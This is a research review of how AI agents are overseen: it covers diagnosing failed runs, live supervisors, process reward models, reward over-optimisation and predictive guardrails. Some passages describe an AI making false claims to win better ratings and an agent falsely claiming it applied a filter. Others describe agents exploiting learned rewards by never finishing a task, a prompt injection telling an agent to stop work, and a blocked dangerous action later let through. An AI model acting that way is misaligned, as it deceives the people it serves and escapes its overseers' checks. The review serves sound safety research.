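The chatbot's false claims in the shop earned it better ratings, but agents also make honest mistakes, such as overlooking a document. An overseer then has to find and correct the mistake, which is difficult even after a run has failed. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the records of 126 failed runs and asked which step contained the decisive mistake. The most accurate of these, GPT-5.5, named the same step as human annotators in 45% of the runs. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50%.

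A run can often be saved at more than one point. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step could help, but an annotator has to choose one. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by testing whether a proposed correction works.

OpsWorld is a simulation of an online retailer's back office. Agents use 15 tools to look up orders, read company documents, issue refunds and send emails. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy next to the current one, or a memo that changes the promised delivery dates but has a dull title. At the end, a program checks that everything is exactly right, including every refund to the cent.

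To test a correction at step $t$, the program repeats the recorded actions up to that point and verifies that the environment responds exactly as before. It then carries out the proposed action $a'$ in place of the agent's original action $a_t$, and the same agent finishes the task by itself. The agent doesn't always behave in the same way, so the program does this five times. It also replays the original action five times as a *placebo*. The score, called *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates:

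$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if the agent completes the task on attempt $j$ and 0 if it fails. The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis could have taken credit for these recoveries.

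One agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. After 44 steps it had paid the right refunds, but the required email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that examined this run rewrote the email at step 43. For seven of them, the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five for the placebo, a causal repair of +80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a correct refund of €2.66 to €12.26 at step 42. None of the five attempts then succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so its correction scored −60 even though the model had access to the full run and was aware that it had failed.

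For the full test, Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. They chose failures that the agent tended to repeat and seldom recovered from. They showed the 13 models each complete run and told them that it had failed, but not why. The models' average causal repair ranged from +32.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7, and none of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. Some failures combine separate mistakes, so correcting a single action may not be enough to repair them.

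### Live supervision of the same runs

In a real company, such a diagnosis would come too late for the customer who received the wrong refund. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when an agent's actions are irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, someone must be able to intervene while the agent is working, because reviewing the actions afterwards isn't enough.

Canale and Soulis therefore had five models supervise the runs step by step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run. The supervisors didn't know which runs would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that had succeeded. Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards. (The differences below come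 from unrounded scores.)

| Model | Causal repair after failure | Causal repair live | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse live than after failure. The other three models showed no clear difference, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a gap of several points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, causal repair was 40.4 points after failure and 36.1 live, so live supervision achieved about nine tenths of the effect.

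GPT-6.1 Sol's low live score seems to come from intervening too early rather than from failing to notice problems. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, but in 40% of the failing runs it acted before the step that it later identified as the one to correct. Also, 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After an early look-up, the agent still has to make the important decision itself and can repeat its mistake. A real supervisor could then intervene again, so the limit of one intervention may exaggerate how much acting early hurts.

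A model diagnosing a failure knew the run had gone wrong, could see how it ended and could correct any step, while a live supervisor could act only before an irreversible action. That restriction probably isn't the main reason for GPT-6.1 Sol's gap, because 90% of its later diagnoses named a step where the live supervisor could also have acted. Canale and Soulis didn't separate the effect of knowing that the run had failed from that of seeing the rest of it.

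The supervisors may have found failing runs unusually easy to recognise. The experiment left out borderline cases, keeping only failed runs that usually failed again when replayed and successful runs that usually succeeded again. All the failures also came from three weaker agents, while most of the successes came from a stronger one, so supervisors could have guessed the outcome by recognising an agent's style. However, they raised fewer false alarms about the weaker agents' successful runs than about the stronger agent's, which suggests that they didn't.

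Zhao and colleagues found it much harder to tell which runs were failing. They tested statistical methods that use the length of a run and the connections between its steps, but not the meaning of the text. On 660 runs of customer-service and similar tasks, the best method ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one less than 70% of the time, even after the runs had finished, compared with 50% for guessing. On 376 software-engineering runs, a rule based only on length reached 79% after the first quarter of the run. But a live overseer couldn't use this rule, because nobody can tell when a run is a quarter done until it ends.

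Hindsight probably helped less in ReplayRCA than in the shop because the outcome revealed less new information. A customer couldn't check the chatbot's claims until after the purchase, whereas a supervisor in OpsWorld could compare a pending refund with the policy or have the agent open a document it had skipped. No one had trained the OpsWorld agents to win the supervisors' approval, either, so their mistakes weren't selected for being hard to notice. An overseer judging a system upgrade that will break a service a month later is more like the customer, because the decisive fact may not be visible anywhere beforehand.

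All the runs came from one simulated company, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures, so these gaps may be larger or smaller for other agents. But a developer who chose a supervisor by how well it explains failures could easily choose the wrong one. Canale and Soulis deducted 5 points for every intervention and found that live supervision by GPT-6.1 Sol was worth +18.1 points over all 87 runs, while live supervision by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with freely available weights, was worth +27.5.

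## Do reward models for long tasks learn the evaluator's forecasting errors?

For long tasks, developers often train a *process reward model*, which scores each step and not only the final result. Its score for step 12 of a 60-step task has to allow for the 48 remaining steps. If the evaluator who supplied the training labels forecast later steps badly, a reward model that fits those labels well will copy the bad forecasts. Developers can also get labels without asking an evaluator for forecasts, but those labels have their own errors.

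### A step score as a forecast

Suppose the only reward is the final result $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reinforcement learning then describes an unfinished task with three quantities:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r\mid s,a\,],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,],\qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ completes the task from state $s$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the chance if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much taking action $a$ first changes the chance of completing the task.

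Suppose an agent at step 12 of setting up the Python project goes on to succeed 60% of the time. If it creates a virtual environment next, its success rate rises to 75%, so that action has an advantage of +0.15. If it instead repeats a failed installation unchanged, its success rate falls to 40%, so that action has an advantage of −0.20.

These figures can differ a lot from how good a step looks. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes the agent away from the page it needs, but it can't succeed otherwise. Clicking the wrong button, on the other hand, often does little harm because the agent can go back.

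In mathematics, a step can also be correct or incorrect regardless of what comes later, so checking it doesn't require a forecast. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that check correctness and for models that forecast the chance of eventual success.

### Where step labels come from

A person or a language model can read and judge each step. In mathematics this may require no forecast, because the evaluator can check the working. Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's actions are not clearly correct or incorrect in the same way. The evaluator then has to estimate where an action leads, and any mistake in its world model affects the label.

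*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced automatic labels for solution steps. Another model, the *completer*, continues from a step several times, and a program checks the final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn these continuations, called rollouts, into a label. A *soft* label is the share that succeed, and a *hard* label is 1 if at least one succeeds. Both are imprecise with few rollouts. If the true chance of success is 50%, a soft label from eight rollouts is typically off by about 18 percentage points. If the true chance is only 5%, a hard label from eight rollouts will still be 1 about a third of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats two successes in eight rollouts as a count rather than as a true probability of 25%.

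Developers can also train a model on final outcomes alone, by showing it part of a run and having it predict how the run ended. According to *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), this method needs less data than rollouts but gives less accurate estimates.

| Source of the label | Whose forecast it contains | Errors it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the step | The person's or model's | Wrong beliefs about what the step will lead to |
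| Rollouts | Nobody's, but it assumes that the completer finishes the task | The completer's weaknesses, chance, and harm that appears after the rollout |
| Final outcomes | The reward model's own | Credit for useless steps in successful runs |

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgements, a language model's judgements and rollouts as labels for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The two tests were to find the first mistake in a solution, or report that there was none, and to pick the best of eight answers. The first test's score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

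| Labels | Number of samples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were the worst for finding mistakes, even though they outnumbered human labels by more than three to one. They were slightly better than the others for choosing answers, which makes sense because they measure the chance of getting the right answer. However, the most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, more often than the answer chosen by any of these reward models.

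Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on only the solutions where rollouts and the language model placed the first mistake at the same step. These made up about 40% of the data, but the reward model found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgements.

### How a sound step can get a bad score

A rollout shows what happens when the completer finishes the task. Suppose that at step 12 an agent could either create a virtual environment or upgrade the system's Python. These invented figures show how often two completers would get the project to run after each choice.

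| Action at step 12 | Strong completer | Weak completer |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual environment | 95% | 25% |
| System upgrade | 90% | 88% |

The weak completer often fails to activate the virtual environment, so its later commands go to the wrong copy of Python. In eight rollouts of each option, the virtual environment might succeed twice and the upgrade seven times. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to prefer the upgrade, although the virtual environment is a sound choice. Even with the strong completer, the upgrade's estimated success rate is 90%, because the rollouts end when the project runs and don't include a service that breaks next month.

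The 25% forecast is correct if the weak agent will finish the task, but it becomes outdated as training improves that agent. One response is to measure progress with a separate reference policy. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes *process advantage verifiers*, which take this approach.

This problem occurs in practice too. *SCAN* (2025) attributes wrong rollout labels mainly to the limits of the completer. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their reward model trained on rollouts accepted 91% of correct solutions to easy problems but only 41% of correct solutions to olympiad problems. But rollout labels don't always err on the strict side. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's own labels accepted 94% of the correct olympiad solutions and located only 7% of the mistakes in flawed ones.

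### What people's preferences between short clips contain

In RLHF for games and robots, people often watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The usual method assumes that they compare only the rewards earned within the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in the second clip, but the coming crash hasn't lowered the reward in the first, so the assumption implies that people prefer the first clip.

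Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. The term $V^*(s_T)$ is the forecast, and it is very low for the car that is about to crash.

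Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and moves usually cost a dollar or two. People learned the rules, practised, and then compared clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Among pairs of clips with the same difference in rewards earned, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. On average, the regret model gave people's choices a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but the regret model assumes that people know the best route, and the researchers had deliberately made that route hard to see from most positions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large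 Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning in the same way, by extending it to a likely outcome.

These participants knew the rules of the van's world. In the earlier treasure example, the person was wrong about the grid, and the learner absorbed the mistake.

#### Which agent does the rater imagine?

To forecast the rest of a run, a rater also has to guess how competent the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect ratings. One group of participants first watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All three groups then chose between fast and cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips.

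After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driver. The difference was small but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They varied how often the agent slipped, meaning that it moved at random, and how often a simulated rater believed it slipped. When the agent never slipped, its average return was 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 3.47 with one who thought it slipped half the time. When the agent did slip half the time, the correct belief gave −7.36 and the belief that it never slipped gave −8.45, because the agent trained with the false belief learned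 to walk too close to the edge. But when the agent slipped 10% of the time, a rater who assumed it never did got better results (3.11) than one who knew the true rate (1.47).

### What goes wrong when training treats a forecast as a reward

A forecast already includes future rewards. If training adds up forecasts from many steps, it can count the same expected success again and again.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the usual learning method can recover the value of each state, plus a constant, instead of the reward. This happens if people compare single steps from the same starting state, judge them by expected future reward, and supply unlimited data.

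Their example has three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state with zero reward, moves to a preparatory state with a reward of −1, then reaches a goal with a large reward and returns to waiting. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the preparatory state +5, because that state usually leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, completing the cycle earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step. The trained agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step.

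Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Learning the advantage instead of the value would avoid this, because staying on the ladder makes no progress. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the usual method learns the advantage if people judge by regret. If the learned advantage is exact, training can use it as a reward without harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent gets the highest total by choosing the best action each time.

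Errors in the learned advantage can still lead the agent to behave badly. Adding the same amount to every step's score doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, so preferences between such clips don't determine that amount. But if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, and the learned score is +1 per step, the agent gets the highest total learned score by never finishing.

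Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the highest-scoring action at each step. They predicted that the better method would depend on whether an agent could earn a positive total reward by going round in a loop. The methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. Averaged over many runs, mistaking the advantage for a reward did little harm, which may help explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

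Standard RLHF for chatbots also largely avoids the problem because its horizon is a single response. A forecast is a sensible score for choosing the best single response, but using similar scores as rewards over a long task is risky. Asking people to compare complete runs would reduce the forecasting, though *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this makes it harder to learn which steps deserve the credit.

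### Process reward models for agents

Xi and colleagues trained a process reward model to predict the chance of success after each action and how much that chance had changed since the previous step. They used it to guide a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, through online shopping (WebShop), a grid world (BabyAI) and a Minecraft-like crafting game (TextCraft). At each step the agent proposed several actions, and the reward model's scores determined which ones to pursue. The table below shows the results for their widest search, with average reward for BabyAI and success rates for the other two tasks.

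| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on expert examples, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with a reward model for final outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model that predicts only the chance of success | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM did much better on two tests and about the same as its closest rival on BabyAI. Each test had 100 tasks or fewer, so small differences mean little. The results show that AgentPRM's scores are useful for choosing actions, but Xi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate its forecasts were. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a different method with the same name, which helped small models outperform versions of GPT-4o on household tasks.

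The tasks were also short, with at most 6 rounds in WebShop and 20 in the others. Length matters because Xi and colleagues avoided extra rollouts by using *temporal-difference learning*, in which the label for a step combines the final result with the reward model's scores for later steps. With their settings, and ignoring discounting, the final result directly determines 77% of the label for the first step of a six-step run, but would determine less than 9% for step 12 of a 60-step run. The rest would come from the reward model's forecasts, so errors in later scores could spread back to earlier steps. Training on real results can correct these errors over time, but the experiment doesn't show how well this works for long tasks.

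### Errors in judging a finished run

Rollouts and outcome-based training still need a way to judge whether a run succeeded. A mistake in that judgment affects the step scores much as a forecasting error would, even though it is made after the run is over.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are. It contains 1,302 finished runs by four web agents, on tasks ranging from shopping to office software. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether the agent repeated itself. Where two experts labelled the same run, they agreed about success 89% of the time.

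None of the 12 automatic judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge called successful had failed. The best, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and recognised 83% of the real successes. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but recognised only 56% of the successes. One judge accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter. Another passed a run in which the agent only put a box of cereal in the cart, although the user had asked it to buy the cereal.

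These errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena tasks, experts found that GPT-4o had succeeded 42% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 33%. The GPT-4o judge estimated their success rates at 50% and 53%. If a developer used that judge to label runs by Qwen2.5-VL, a reward model could predict the labels perfectly and still overestimate the average chance of success at the start of a task by about 19 percentage points.

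Side effects were much harder to judge. When a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, reported a side effect, it was wrong at least 92% of the time. It also missed 24% to 68% of the side effects the experts had found, depending on what information it received. The experts' answers were partly forecasts, because the experts were asked whether an action *could* lead to side effects.

Much stronger models have since replaced these judges, so the exact figures are out of date. However, the CatchBench results described earlier show that newer models still have trouble finding the decisive mistake in a failed run.

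### What happens when training pushes too hard

*Over-optimisation* occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising but its true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell.

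*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. A formula from the earlier work also fitted these methods well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in true quality, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data, and $d$ is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The improvement peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then declines.

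Wider search can have a similar effect on agents. When Xi and colleagues used an outcome reward model to guide a very small agent in WebShop, its success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as they increased the number of options at each step. They suggest reward hacking or false positives as possible causes.

Newer work estimates how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the improvement is at most

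$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, and developers need more data. But the limit rises very slowly with data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by less than 40%.

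They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they took the best result from choosing among up to 8,192 responses. These results rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were error-free. The trend persisted when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

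However, these experiments treat the gold-standard model as correct by definition, so they measure only the errors a reward model makes in copying it. If a real evaluator always underestimates delayed breakage, a reward model trained on more of that evaluator's comparisons will reproduce the underestimate more faithfully.

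## Do checks that predict consequences before an action make agents safer?

A *predictive guardrail* predicts the consequences of an agent's proposed action, and warns the agent or blocks the action before it runs. In several experiments, agents broke fewer rules when they had to obey such a check. Predictions that agents could ignore helped much less, and there is little evidence that either kind of check prevents harm that appears long after the action.

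### How SafePred checks an action

Chen and colleagues, whose paper describes the Python problem, built a guardrail called SafePred to catch such mistakes. It checks each proposed action as follows:

1. It collects the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies.
2. A language model acts as the world model and makes two predictions in words. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen. The long-term one describes whether the action will help or obstruct the task, and whether it will be hard to undo.
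3. The same model compares these predictions with the policies and lists those that the action would violate.
4. A formula turns the violations into a risk score $r$. If $r\le\tau$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, the agent may run the action.
5. If the score is higher, the agent receives an explanation and advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

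For the Python upgrade, SafePred's short-term prediction might be that the terminal will show a newer version, and its long-term prediction that the package manager may stop working. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable.

In one recorded case, an agent was supposed to indent nine lines of a program, but the screen showed a message with an instruction to stop work immediately. The message was a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. The agent was about to give up. The world model predicted that if it did, the screen would stay the same and the task would fail permanently, and it gave a risk score of 0.8. It also generated advice to ignore the message, select the lines and press the tab key.

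### What SafePred's gains consist of

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm has tasks in ordinary desktop programs, some with prompt injections and others in which the agent may do harm unprompted. WASP consists of prompt injections on websites. The agent was GPT-4o, and Qwen3-Max made the predictions. HarmonyGuard, which also used Qwen3-Max, compares actions with written policies but doesn't predict their later effects.

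| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, and it's unusual for a safety check to raise task completion this much. But most of the improvement in safety was on immediate risks. On OS-Harm, the agent followed the policies in 12 more of the 100 tasks with SafePred than without a guardrail. Only three of those 12 were among the 44 tasks that Chen and colleagues classify as having long-term risks, such as insecure code or passwords stored as plain text. The agent had already followed the policies in 41 of those 44 without a guardrail.

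The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for these long-term tasks, but this seems to be the overall figure copied by mistake, since 35% of 44 is not a whole number. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total leaves 11 completed long-term tasks, one more than the agent completed without a guardrail. With general safety instructions, the agent also complied fully on the long-term tasks but completed only one of them.

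A language model judged whether agents had followed the policies, and on OS-Harm it also judged whether they had completed the task. The policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had a good description of what the tests would count as harmful. A company that installs a guardrail can write down the dangers it knows about, but it may not have thought of the one that ends up causing harm.

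It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better predictions. When Chen and colleagues had guardrails label individual steps in WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred labeled 90.6% correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advice and replanning may explain more of the difference between the two guardrails than its predictions do. The check also nearly doubled token use and tripled running time compared with an agent without a guardrail.

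Prediction can take much less computation if the guardrail doesn't generate text. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that keeps a numerical summary of the run. For each proposed action, it estimates the immediate danger and whether the run is heading towards a dangerous action. In training, steps shortly before a dangerous action also count as risky, and the closest ones count most. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, and it intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. A guardrail that stopped every run immediately would score 100% on that measure, so the tests with working agents are more informative. In those tests, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agents' usefulness.

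### Optional advice and enforced checks

The most thorough test of what predictions contribute is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. (The lead author is not the Zhao of *CatchBench*.) They compared three settings:

- *No prediction*: the agent acts on its own judgement.
- *Optional prediction*: the agent can ask a world model about an action, and is free to ignore the answer.
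- *Enforced check*: the world model examines the agent's proposed actions and can block them. The agent then has to propose something else, which the world model examines again.

Predictions worked much as they do in SafePred. The main comparison used the same model as both agent and world model, so the agent couldn't benefit from a more capable model's predictions.

One environment, HarnessAudit, contains digital workflows such as filing a compliance report. It scores agents from 0 to 100 on both safety and completion. The safety score falls when an agent exceeds its limits on tools, files or the flow of information, and the completion score includes partial credit.

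| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

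Optional predictions changed safety by between −3.41 and +2.61 points. Enforced checks improved safety for all four models, by an average of 6.7 points, but reduced completion by an average of 3.6 points. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest safety gain and the largest drop in completion.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for safety in three sets of runs without predictions. But optional predictions lowered its score by 3.4 to 5.9 points, whether they came from Qwen itself, Gemini or DeepSeek. Enforced checks raised its score by 8.3 points when Qwen checked itself, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other two predictors.

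The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. The main safety measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed every safety check. Enforced checks raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. It fell by 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points for the other two models. All these rates are low, although the agents completed at least 77% of the tasks when counting task completion alone.

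Enforced checks used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions on the workflows and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks, because the world model has to reread the history for each check and the agent has to revise blocked actions.

### Missing risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions of seven models on recorded runs. They gave each model a run up to a proposed action and had it predict whether that action would violate a safety rule. The model also had to predict whether particular later actions would violate one, up to five steps ahead in the workflows and two in the household tasks.

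Several models had much lower *recall* for later actions, meaning they predicted a smaller share of the violations that occurred. Their overall accuracy could remain fairly stable because most actions are safe. On the workflows, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall for every later step than for the current action, whatever rules or prediction method it used. But Qwen-AgentWorld, the model trained to simulate environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged later steps directly, and on the household tasks, some models' recall recovered for steps further ahead.

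This test is stricter about timing than a real guardrail needs to be. If an agent will publish private data in two steps and the model predicts that it will happen in three, the model gets both the second and third steps wrong, even though its warning would still have been useful. The model also has to guess what the agent will do next, so it may miss a violation without misunderstanding the consequences of the current action. But an overseer deciding whether to allow that action faces the same uncertainty.

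Giving a model the relevant rules could improve recall. A model told that personal identifiers must not leave the company can look for them in a report, while one given only general guidance has to infer that publishing them would be harmful.

### Does the content of a prediction matter?

If foresight makes agents safer, false predictions should remove the benefit. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed the information the agent received from the enforced check. In the most extreme version, they reversed the predictions, so that the check tended to block actions originally predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. In another version, they replaced the predictions with real results from first running the proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment.

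| Check on workflows | Qwen3.5-27B: safety | Qwen3.5-27B: completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety | GLM-5.3-Flash: completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety | Gemini-3.7-Flash: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

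Reversed predictions gave all three models their highest safety scores, but the agents completed very little. This is probably because most proposed actions are safe, so a reversed check blocks nearly everything, and an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. A higher safety score alone therefore doesn't show that a guardrail predicted any consequences correctly. With normal predictions, though, Qwen's safety rose by 8.3 points while its completion fell by only 1.2, so inactivity can't easily explain that gain.

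In a milder test, Zhao and colleagues kept the risk judgement but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion fell to 71.9. This suggests that the agent needed a meaningful explanation to find another way to finish the task, but not to become safer. The check still used the original risk judgement to decide what to block, so the result doesn't show that the prediction was useless. Gemini, however, was both less safe and less successful with irrelevant text than with normal predictions.

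The sandbox removed errors about the immediate effect of an action. This helped Gemini considerably but made almost no difference to the safety of Qwen or GLM. An action can pass every check in the sandbox and still cause harm later, as the Python upgrade could.

A check can also correctly block a dangerous action, then allow it later while the danger remains. In one household task, the agent wanted to pour water next to a live power strip. The check blocked this and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output said that the strip was still live but described the hazard as manageable, with a risk score of 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the task's safety check.

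### Agents that ignore or misread simulations

An optional prediction can help only if the agent requests it. Agents consulted the world model at least once in 25% to 47% of runs in the workflow tests, and in no more than 16% of runs in the household tests. They sometimes treated its answer as permission. One agent had prepared a compliance report and queried the world model about filing it. The world model identified no risk, and the agent filed the report, which the benchmark recorded as a violation of an access rule.

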